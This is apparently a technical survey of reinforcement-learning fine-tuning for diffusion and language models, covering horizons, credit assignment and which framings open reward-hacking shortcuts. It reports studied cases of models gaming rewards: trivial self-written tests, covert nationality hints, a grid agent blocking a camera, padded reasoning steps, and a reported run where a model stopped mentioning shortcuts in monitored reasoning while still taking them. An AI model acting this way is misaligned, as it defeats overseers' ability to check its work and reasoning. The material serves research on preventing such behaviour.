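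Lee and colleagues found that training was more stable with $\gamma^T$ close to zero, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the total number of steps. A discount factor of 0.9 over 50 steps, for example, gives 0.005. They justify the discount by arguing that early steps have less effect on the final image because so much randomness follows. That fits poorly with the evidence from Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, where early steps produced the largest gains. A better justification is that predictions of the finished image are inaccurate when the current state is very noisy, a limitation they mention themselves. The discount reduces the influence of rewards based on those predictions.

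On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAV reached a predicted beauty rating of 8.04, compared with 6.83 for DDPO, and its images were more varied and matched their prompts better. But DAV also differs from DDPO in its search and its loss, so these scores are weak evidence that the discount helps.

### A state of limited size

A language model's usual state is the prompt plus everything written so far. This state contains all the information that could matter, but it keeps growing. In a standard model, each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the total compute for attention grows with the square of the length. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) keeps the long horizon but limits the size of the state.

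The Delethink method splits reasoning into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens. At the end of a chunk, it clears the context and starts again with the prompt, the first 100 tokens of the original reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens of the previous chunk. It copies this text word for word instead of summarizing it. The model then writes up to 4,000 new tokens before the next reset. Five chunks allow about 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

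The reward comes only at the end of the episode, and GRPO gives every token in every chunk the same advantage. If a partial result near the end of one chunk helps a later chunk reach the right answer, training makes that text more likely, so the model can learn to leave itself useful text. Training would provide no such signal if the episode ended with each chunk.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 40,000 competition maths problems. With the same 24,000-token limit, Delethink did better than ordinary full-context training on three maths competitions and matched or slightly exceeded it on science questions and programming. Ordinary training with 8,000 tokens scored 5.5% lower than Delethink, so the Delethink model did use the later chunks.

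Delethink saves little time at this length, taking 215 seconds per training step compared with 248.5 with the full context, because it has to process the copied text again in each chunk. The savings grow quickly as the reasoning gets longer. At an average length of about 94,000 tokens, training would take an estimated 7 months on one H100 processor with Delethink and 27 months with the full context.

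Delethink also kept improving when it could reason for up to 128,000 tokens, far beyond its training limit, while the ordinary model leveled off. Part of this improvement comes from generating text in chunks rather than from the training. When Aghajohari and colleagues did this with the ordinary model, without retraining it, its accuracy rose by nearly 4%. They suspect that a model given only a short context behaves as if it had plenty of room left and keeps reasoning.

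What the model learns to pass on is less clear. They describe it as a "textual state" sufficient to continue the reasoning, but most of the evidence is about accuracy rather than the content of the copied text. Untrained models already recovered most of their full-context accuracy when working in chunks, so they must often restate what they need. RL therefore probably strengthens an existing behavior. With 8,000-token chunks, reducing the copied text from 7,000 to 1,000 tokens made almost no difference for models from the same family as the trained one, but a larger Qwen3 model needed more.

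Some tasks require more memory than the state can hold. On 7×7 crosswords, two large models did about as well when reasoning in chunks as with the full context, but on 14×14 crosswords they did worse, because words they had already found could drop out of the context. InftyThink instead has the model write explicit summaries of its reasoning, and *InftyThink+* (2026) develops this approach with RL.

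### Shortening the horizon on purpose

A long horizon lets a model learn to prepare for later rewards, including by undesirable means. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a shorter horizon prevents this, using a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary RL credits an action with its own reward plus all later ones, while MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. The overseer must predict that usefulness rather than observe what happens.

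In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The code's reward was based on the share of tests it passed. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the code's reward also counted towards the tests.

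The following made-up rewards illustrate the difference:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit for tests, ordinary RL | Credit for tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Ordinary RL favors trivial tests because they make the second step easier. MONA removes that incentive but doesn't reward thorough tests, so the model's original habits still affect which tests it writes. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with ordinary RL learned to write trivial tests. They earned more measured reward than models trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

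In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewrite, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application, this model's accuracy dropped sharply, while that of the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

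The result depended on the source of the foresight. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model completed each episode, and the outcome served as the approval for the summary. The hidden hints came back, even though training still optimized one step at a time. CollabLLM also optimizes one reply at a time but bases its reward on simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues' analysis implies that such a reward creates much the same incentives as training over the whole simulated conversation.

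A third task varied the horizon directly. An agent in a small grid world is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Longer horizons made this cheating more likely, but when the overseer's judgments were noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the intended task well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed that, in the released results, neural-network agents trained with ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of cases and those trained with MONA in none.

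Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with a trained one. The best agent never cheated, but it completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so it may have learned too little to cheat or to complete the task. The experiment leaves open whether MONA works with a realistic overseer.

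MONA can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

These results only partly apply to single outputs. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when a reward or a response from the environment arrives. A reply with one reward at the end is therefore a single step, and for a single step MONA and ordinary RL are the same if they use the same reward. If a model wrote its tests and its code in one reply and received one score, either method would reinforce trivial tests. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a step, such as writing code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output.

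Treating each token as an action doesn't shorten the horizon either, because standard training passes the final reward back to every token. To use MONA within a reply, a trainer would have to split the reply into parts, have an overseer rate each one, and keep later rewards from reaching earlier parts. Delethink's chunk boundaries would be natural places to split the reasoning. But the model would learn to leave useful text for the next chunk only if the overseer could recognize that text as useful.

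## Which shortcuts does each framing make available?

Some shortcuts come from a flaw in the reward itself, while others arise because the framing makes that flaw easier to exploit or adds a new one. If the reward depends only on whether the words in an image are legible, a blurred scene with perfect lettering gets the maximum reward, whether the framing treats the image as one action or many. But if the trainer rewards every reasoning step, a model can increase its total reward just by writing more steps.

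*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward hackable if a model that maximizes it does worse on the true goal than the model did before training. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a broader test: the maximizing model need only do worse than some other available model. It treats the whole response as one action and shows that the rule for combining several rewards can be the flaw. Suppose a trainer adds scores for correctness and friendliness, but users care mostly about correctness. A correct, curt reply with 0.9 and 0.2 (total 1.1) then scores lower than a wrong, charming one with 0.3 and 1.0 (total 1.3). Splitting the replies into tokens would leave these totals unchanged, so this flaw exists in either framing.

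### Rewards read from the finished image

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on text accuracy or GenEval and measured how qualities outside the reward changed. HPSv3, like PickScore, is a model of human preference. The variety score measures how much images for the same prompt differ. The runs with a KL penalty also omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

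| Reward and method | Score on the reward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Text 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
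| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

Without a KL penalty, the images became noisy and more alike, with blurred backgrounds. The penalty prevented this but greatly slowed learning. GARDO is an attempt to prevent these problems while keeping learning fast, and it changes the training in three ways.

It applies the KL penalty only to images with high suspicion scores. An image's score is the share of the batch it beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on two other reward models. For example, an image that beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two models scores 0.65. Penalizing roughly the top 10% of images by this score was enough.

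GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model after 100 updates, or sooner if the two have drifted too far apart. It then multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group. Taken literally, this formula shrinks most positive advantages, because similar images are much less than 1 apart, but shrinks those of unusual images least. Adding this multiplication raised variety in the GenEval run from 19.98 to 24.95.

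Freedom to move away from the original model improved accuracy on object counts outside the training range. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, the model trained with GARDO drew exactly ten with an accuracy of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for training without a penalty and 0.01 before training. Training with a KL penalty of the same strength on every image gave an accuracy of only 0.09.

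GARDO reduces over-optimization but doesn't remove it, since the HPSv3 score in the GenEval run still ended below its starting value. The paper also reports predicted beauty and ImageReward as "unseen" measures, but GARDO uses the two models behind them to choose which images to penalize, so the table above leaves them out.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences in reward. Dropping this step helped a little even without a penalty, raising the HPSv3 score in the text run from 8.11 to 8.32.

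### Does the chain of steps cause the damage?

Giving every denoising step the same final reward, as Flow-GRPO does, yields an unbiased gradient of the same objective as the one-step framing, so it adds noise but no new optimum. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) claims more than this supports when it blames reward hacking in diffusion models on the shared reward, arguing that it encourages shortcuts such as repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns.

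One-step training showed similar damage. He et al. repeated the GenEval test with DiffusionNFT, which trains on finished images. Without a penalty, it reached a GenEval score of 0.94 in 400 steps, while HPSv3 fell to 5.66 and variety to 11.78. Both are worse than Flow-GRPO's results at almost the same GenEval score. The two methods also differ in their losses and samplers, so this isn't a controlled comparison of framings, but it shows that the damage doesn't depend on treating each step as an action. With GARDO added, DiffusionNFT reached a GenEval score of 0.95 and an HPSv3 of 12.17, well above the original model, but variety recovered only to 14.57.

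The denoising chain may still affect how variety disappears. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) used DDPO to raise the predicted beauty of generated faces from 5.11 to 5.58. The new images clustered around the highest-scoring image from the original model. To find which steps were responsible, they started generation with the fine-tuned model and switched to the original one partway through. The early, noisy steps had the largest effect.

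Their remedy changes where the episode begins. It adds noise to a finished image up to an intermediate step, then trains only on the remaining steps. The broad features of the image are mostly settled by then, so training mainly changes details. They report more varied images than with DDPO at similar average rewards. This is fairly direct evidence about a framing choice, because the underlying algorithm stays the same, but it comes from a model of faces and may not carry over to varied prompts.

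### A reference model that follows the policy

A penalty offers less protection when the reference model moves. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, work out the effect for an idealized case where training reaches the optimum in every round and the result becomes the next reference. Each round multiplies an output's probability by its weight $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ again, so after $K$ rounds

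$$p^{(K)}(x)\propto p^{(0)}(x)\,e^{K r(x)/\beta}.$$

If two outputs start out equally likely and have weights of 3 and 1, their probabilities split 75/25 after one round, 90/10 after two and 99.6/0.4 after five. The penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. The same thing would happen to a token decoder, because the effect doesn't depend on the number of actions. Using a running average of the model as the reference slows the process but doesn't stop it.

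GARDO's resets carry the same risk. When He and colleagues extended their text run from 600 to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51. The drop is small so far, but it is in the direction the formula predicts.

Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) also uses a moving reference, but adds a fixed anchor. The method trains on finished images and starts from the formula for the tilted distribution, which says that an image's reward equals $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the reference plus a constant, $\beta\log Z$. Nobody can compute the constant, but it is the same for every image with the same prompt. Subtracting a group average from both sides therefore removes it:

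$$r(x_i)-\bar r=\beta\left[\log\frac{p(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}-\overline{\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}}\right].$$

CRD estimates the log-ratios from denoising errors and uses a squared loss to match differences in log-ratio between images to differences in reward, with $\beta$ setting the scale. If $\beta=1$ and one image's reward is 0.6 higher than another's, the loss is lowest when its log-ratio is also 0.6 higher.

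The anchor is a second penalty on moving away from the original model. Its strength rises with the image's reward, so the model can change quickly while its images are poor and is held closer to the original once they score well. CRD also updates its moving reference slowly. When Zhu and colleagues updated it quickly, the reward rose faster, but the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds.

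### Guidance and noise while the reward is measured

Zhu and colleagues also compared several methods on text accuracy, with ImageReward and HPSv2.1 as measures outside the reward. Guidance here means classifier-free guidance.

| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.279 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 | Not given |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.282 |
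| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 0.196 |
| AWM without guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 | 0.203 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.283 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.281 |
| CRD, guidance added at test time | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.290 |

DiffusionNFT and AWM without guidance have the highest text accuracy and by far the worst images. The sampling conditions explain much more of this damage than the number of actions does. Both methods treat the finished image as the action, but so does AWM with guidance, which ended slightly above the original model on both measures. Zhu and colleagues reported AWM and DiffusionNFT at early checkpoints because both got worse later, so the damage is probably worse than the table shows.

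A likely reason is that images generated without guidance start out weaker, and a reward for legible text does not reward any other improvement. CRD also generates its training images without guidance, but its anchor is the original model with guidance, which pulls the images towards the quality users expect.

Guidance at test time can improve the scores by itself, which complicates the comparison. Adding it to CRD raised ImageReward by 0.17, far less than the 1.60 gap between the two AWM rows. The step-by-step runs of Choi and colleagues also had better side metrics with guidance, so the effect isn't specific to one framing. Guidance isn't a complete remedy, because in a separate run it lowered AWM's GenEval score from 0.91 to 0.86, and the images had oversaturated colors.

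CRD's last row also shows that a learned score can depend on the training conditions. When Zhu and colleagues added guidance that the model had not been trained with, text accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.87.

The evidence about added noise is less direct. Savani and colleagues improved Flow-GRPO with a cleaner sampler, which suggests that leftover noise had been distorting the rewards. None of these studies scored matched images with and without the noise, which would be necessary to measure how much a reward responds to the noise itself.

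### Rewards paid at every step

With a reward for each reasoning step, the framing can create shortcuts that a single final reward doesn't offer. Standard RL credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. These made-up scores show the problem, along with two other ways of combining them:

| Reply | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
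| Wrong last step | 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.33 | −0.8 |
| The same, with six easy steps added | eight of 0.9, one of −0.8 | 6.4 | 0.71 | −0.8 |
| A plan that never attempts the problem | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The padded wrong answer has the highest sum. Padding also raises the mean, but it can't raise the minimum.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose a method called PURE that credits a reply by its weakest step. Every step up to and including the weakest receives the lowest score, and later steps receive nothing. To implement this, PURE multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for low scores:

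$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i.$$

At the $T=0.1$ used in training, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. The rest of the program can then add up the transformed scores as usual.

The paper's example is a real reply with three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summing the scores gives the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and gives every solution step negative credit, so a model trained this way learns to plan and never solve. PURE's rule, with a softer setting of $T=1$, gives all nine steps negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

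Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems using only process rewards. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five maths benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. With PURE, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the best average was 49.3%. The runs used the same scoring model and data, so the comparison is a controlled test of how step scores are converted into credit.

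But PURE only delayed the problem. At step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and this happened in every run that used process rewards alone. The model had learned to write "Thank you" or nothing. The scoring model processes text from left to right, without access to what follows, so it gave these empty replies high scores even though no solution came after them. In the table above, the plan that attempts nothing scores higher than the correct solution under all three rules for a similar reason.

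PURE's credit rule can also favor a worse step over a better one when all the scores are positive. Suppose the first step scores 0.5 and the model can choose a second step that scores 0.4 or 0.9. The 0.4 step lowers the minimum but receives credit of 0.4 because it is now the weakest step, while the 0.9 step receives none because the weakest step came before it. Giving every step the final minimum would avoid this. The bias matters less when wrong steps have negative scores, as they did in the paper's example.

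Adding a final-answer check to the process rewards for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Checking every answer, without process rewards, gave 48.3%. Nine tenths of that five-point gap comes from one benchmark, AMC23, but the combination also scored higher on two other base models. Answer checks can also be flawed. In another run, the checker marked some long, repetitive replies as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

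Later work supports choosing the minimum over the mean. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared the two on medical questions under otherwise identical settings. With the mean, the process reward approached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy ended 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. That drop is small, but the reward had become almost useless as a guide to accuracy. With the minimum, accuracy stayed above the starting level.

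### Who decides what counts as a step?

A language model can control part of the framing because it determines where each reasoning step ends, whereas a denoising sampler has a fixed number of steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average step score led models to break simple operations into many tiny steps. Dividing the step rewards by the number of steps shrank solutions to a single step.

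Cheng and colleagues found that their baseline created a single-step shortcut. They subtracted the average step reward of the other replies from the reward for each step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step reply loses 1.0 and a one-step reply loses 0.1, even if both earned the same reward. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Spreading the baseline over tokens, with a fixed divisor, removed the incentive. Dividing by reply length causes a related problem because it favors long wrong answers.

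*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists process rewards as "harder to hack" than final rewards and cites potential-based shaping as a guarantee that they preserve the best policy. That guarantee applies when the trainer rewards the change in score between states and sets the score to zero at the end, but not when the trainer rewards the scores themselves, as in the runs that collapsed.

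Other recent studies also report the process reward rising while the final reward falls. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques learned to repeat identical ones. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 gave an average score of 0.568, close to the 0.559 from the final reward alone. This remedy could also work for text, although the agent is only a parallel because it acts in an outside environment.

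### Rewards that read only part of the output

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and a reward can depend on the thinking, the answer or both. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

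Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training, so the model wasn't behaving better even though it mentioned shortcuts less. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time, a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, and the penalty for a shortcut visible in the reasoning is 0.8.

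| Behavior | Expected reward without the penalty | Expected reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty gives the generator a reason to stay silent but not to answer honestly. These totals are the same whether the reply is treated as one action or thousands, so the problem comes from which part of the output the reward depends on. A penalty based on a reliable check of the answer would lower the total for both kinds of shortcut to 0.2 and make an honest attempt the best choice.

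Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and mentions of shortcuts there stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning shortcuts in the other run, although runs described only as "comparable" may differ in other ways. Some pressure may remain even when the reward depends only on the answer, because the reward still changes the probabilities of the reasoning tokens that led to that answer.

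The table sets out the shortcuts by the choice that allows them. "Controlled" means that an experiment changed that choice and little else.

| Shortcut | Responsible choice | Visible sign | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor images that satisfy a narrow reward | The reward, under either framing | Reward rises while other quality measures fall | KL penalty, on all images or only suspicious ones | Seen in both framings; no controlled comparison between them |
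| Nearly identical images | Possibly training the earliest denoising steps | Images for one prompt become more alike | Start episodes from partly noised images; favor unusual good images | Same algorithm with a different start, on faces |
| Gradual drift past the penalty | A moving reference, under either framing | Distance from the original model keeps growing | Fixed anchor; slower reference updates | Derivation and an ablation |
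| Good scores only under training conditions | Scoring images without the guidance used later | Score changes when guidance changes | Train under the conditions of use, or anchor to the guided model | Measured for guidance; only plausible for noise |
| Padding with easy steps | Summing or averaging step scores | More steps and higher process reward, lower accuracy | Credit the weakest step; check some final answers | Controlled |
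| One enormous step | Baseline or divisor based on the number of steps | Step count falls to one | Baseline spread over tokens | Observed in training |
| Silent shortcuts | A reward that reads the reasoning | Fewer mentions, but no fewer shortcuts | Penalize the answer, not the reasoning | Comparable run with the reasoning hidden |
| Long wrong answers | Dividing by reply length | Failures grow longer than successes | Divide by a constant | Controlled |
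| Making a later step easier to pass | A horizon that covers both steps | Measured reward rises while separate tests get worse | MONA | Controlled |

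## What does "policy" refer to in a fine-tuned generator?

Turning on guidance at test time lowered the text accuracy of a model trained without it, although the network was the same. Whether the policy was also the same depends on what the word covers. Turner, in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, defines a policy as the network together with its sampling procedure, because only the two together give each output a probability. Papers on generators use the word in at least six ways:

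| "Policy" means | Two generators have the same policy if | What training leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token distribution | Every token has the same probability after every text | Decoding settings, such as temperature |
| Distribution over whole outputs | Every finished output is equally likely, by whatever path | Ideally, with a KL penalty, the odds between outputs with equal rewards |
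| One denoising step | Every noisy image leads to the same distribution over next images | The preset noise level and usually the starting noise |
| Network plus sampler settings | Both the network's outputs and the settings match | The settings, unless the trainer learns them too |
| Filling order | Every partly blank text gives the same probabilities for positions | The frozen network that writes the tokens |
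| Choice of starting noise | Every prompt gives the same distribution over noise | The whole generator |

Two generators can share a policy in one sense but not in another. For example, two diffusion models can produce the same distribution of images through different denoising steps. A reply to Turner's post gives the example of AlphaZero, a board-game program that contains a "policy network" but also searches through possible moves before it plays, so the network's output is only loosely related to the move the program chooses.

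### When the deployed sampler differs from the trained one

If $z(y)$ is a language model's logit for token $y$, sampling at temperature $\tau$ gives that token the probability

$$\pi^{(\tau)}(y)=\frac{\exp(z(y)/\tau)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(z(y')/\tau)}.$$

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that the token probabilities multiply into a different distribution over replies at each temperature. A low temperature makes each token choice more predictable, but it doesn't always favor the most likely reply. Suppose a model writes two-token replies, starting with A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A it writes A or B equally often, and after B it always writes A. BA is the most likely reply, with probability 0.4, but lowering the temperature makes it less likely because the model starts with A more often.

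| Reply | Probability at $\tau=1$ | Token choices at $\tau=0.5$ | Whole replies at $\tau=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| AB | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| BA | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Lowering the temperature makes the reply BA rarer if each token is an action, but more common if the whole reply is the action. Ordinary samplers apply temperature to each token, so they make BA rarer.

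Another setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$ and drops the rest. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) used $p = 0.95$ in training and $p = 0.7$ in validation. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, the training sampler can produce any of the first three, but the validation sampler can produce only the first two. As a result, some replies that earned a reward in training can't occur in validation.

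Temperature had little effect in one direct test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) sampled the same RL-trained Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded. The model solved 58.25% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8, a spread of about four problems.

Temperature can matter more when comparing a trained model with its starting point. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), an RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B solved more AIME 2025 problems than the base model sampled at one temperature, no matter how many samples the base model was given. When the base model was sampled at several temperatures, each model failed on only three problems, though the RL-trained model was still clearly better on a single attempt. So whether RL taught the model to solve new problems depends partly on whether "base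 policy" refers to the base model at one temperature or at many.

Some methods learn the temperature. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) favors temperatures at which high-reward replies would have been likely. In *ReMaRL* (2026), a policy learns the filling order for a frozen masked diffusion model. This policy can also learn a temperature, because multiplying all its confidence scores by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature. Tuning the temperature of a simpler sampler closed part of the gap to the learned policy.

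### A measured gap in image generation

Image models often train with a random sampler and run with a deterministic one. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, measured the difference by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO to score well on ImageReward. The training sampler had a noise setting of 1.2, where 1 is the standard amount and 0 is deterministic. These are the scores on prompts about animals:

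| Training steps | Deterministic (ODE) | Random (SDE) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.11 |

Users of the deterministic sampler would get lower scores than the training run reported, but RL didn't create the gap. The gap was larger before training, when the two samplers should agree in theory, so it probably came from finite step sizes and errors in the network. The deterministic sampler improved slightly more during training, by 0.54 compared with 0.49.

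The mismatch can become serious when rewards collapse. In a longer run with PickScore as the reward, the gap on ImageReward fell from 0.160 to 0.020 by step 1,400, then jumped to 0.564 with the collapse at step 1,476. At that point, the random sampler's scores alone would have understated the damage to the deployed images. With FLUX and MixGRPO, the gap went the other way, and the deterministic sampler scored higher on ImageReward than the partly random one used in training.

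*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) trained with the memoryless schedule and also found no large discrepancy when it switched to an ODE sampler. It warns that classifier-free guidance disrupts the relationship between the two samplers. *LaDi-RL* (2026) describes training without guidance as building the effect of guidance into the network. If so, adding guidance at deployment may make its effect on the images too strong.

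### Choosing the noise for a frozen generator

A trainer can also leave the generator alone and learn only which noise to start it from. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach for robots that use a diffusion model to choose their movements. With a deterministic sampler, the robot's situation $s$ and the starting noise $w$ determine the movement $g(s,w)$. Their method, DSRL, trains a much smaller network to pick $w$. The generator then becomes part of the environment:

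$$P'(\cdot\mid s,w)=P(\cdot\mid s,g(s,w)),\qquad r'(s,w)=r(s,g(s,w)).$$

$P$ gives the probabilities of the robot's next state, and $r$ gives the reward. The primed versions describe the same process with noise as the action. Almost any RL algorithm can work on this new process. This approach needs only the generator's outputs, so it could adapt a private model through a company's interface. In some cases, the robot's success rate rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes.

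*A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Miao, Poupart and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to images with Noise PPO. The prompt is the state, the starting noise is the only action, and a frozen image model turns the noise into a picture, which reward models score. The policy is a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the prompt. A separate network of about 187 million parameters computes both.

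The gains were small. On a benchmark of 1,632 prompts, the sum of three reward scores rose from 55.29 to 55.58. DDPO scored 50.72, but that run started from a different model, which scored 51.16, so the comparison doesn't show that choosing the noise works better than fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues trained with four denoising steps, and the benefit shrank as they added steps at test time.

One limit is that the generator works as intended only on noise that resembles its training noise. Random noise with 16,384 coordinates almost always has a length within 3 of 128, and *LoRN* (2026) notes that image quality drops when the noise departs from this typical length. Noise PPO discourages this with a KL penalty on departures from ordinary noise. Another limit is that some desirable outputs may not be reachable from any starting noise.

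Under this meaning of "policy", replacing the generator with a newer version leaves the policy the same but changes its environment, so noise that worked well with the old version may not work well with the new one.

### Reward maximization or Bayesian inference?

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) question whether a language model should count as a policy. A policy is supposed to choose the best action, while a generative model is supposed to produce varied outputs. Plain reward maximization puts all the probability on the reply with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse and point out that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it, because any probability on the second-best reply lowers the expected reward.

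With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is the tilted distribution, in which the reference model acts as the prior and the reward as evidence. Training then amounts to variational inference, the search for the distribution closest to a target that is hard to sample from directly.

Suppose a model gives three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third contains a swear word. Clean replies earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0.

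| | First clean reply | Second clean reply | Reply with swear word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reward maximization | Any share | The rest | 0 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Prior with swearing ruled out | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

The Bayesian targets keep the 5:3 ratio between the clean replies, whereas reward maximization allows any ratio. Korbak and colleagues recommend choosing the target before deciding how to reach it. For example, discarding replies with swear words and sampling again would reach the target in the last row without any training. Separating the two decisions also makes it easier to tell a badly chosen target from a poor approximation of a good one.

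The two descriptions of the penalized objective are mathematically equivalent, so the algebra can't show that one is better. They also argue that RL without a divergence term leads to collapse, while Generative Distributional Control gets comparable results by minimizing a different divergence, which isn't equivalent to RL. This is good evidence that the divergence is important when outputs need to vary. It is less relevant to a maths problem with one correct answer, although a full distribution is still useful there for measuring uncertainty or taking a majority vote.

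The Bayesian reading is weakest for recipes without a KL penalty. Their formal optimum is the collapsed distribution, which they don't reach mainly because training stops early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes early stopping as implicit KL regularization but doubts that the formal result still holds.

A small calculation supports this doubt. Suppose two prompts each have one good and one bad reply, and a separate logit controls each choice. The good reply starts at probability 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.01 for the second. A Bayesian update with the same evidence would raise both logits equally. A policy-gradient step raises each in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for the first and about 0.01 for the second, so the first moves about 25 times as far. Stopping training early therefore gives a different distribution from the Bayesian one.

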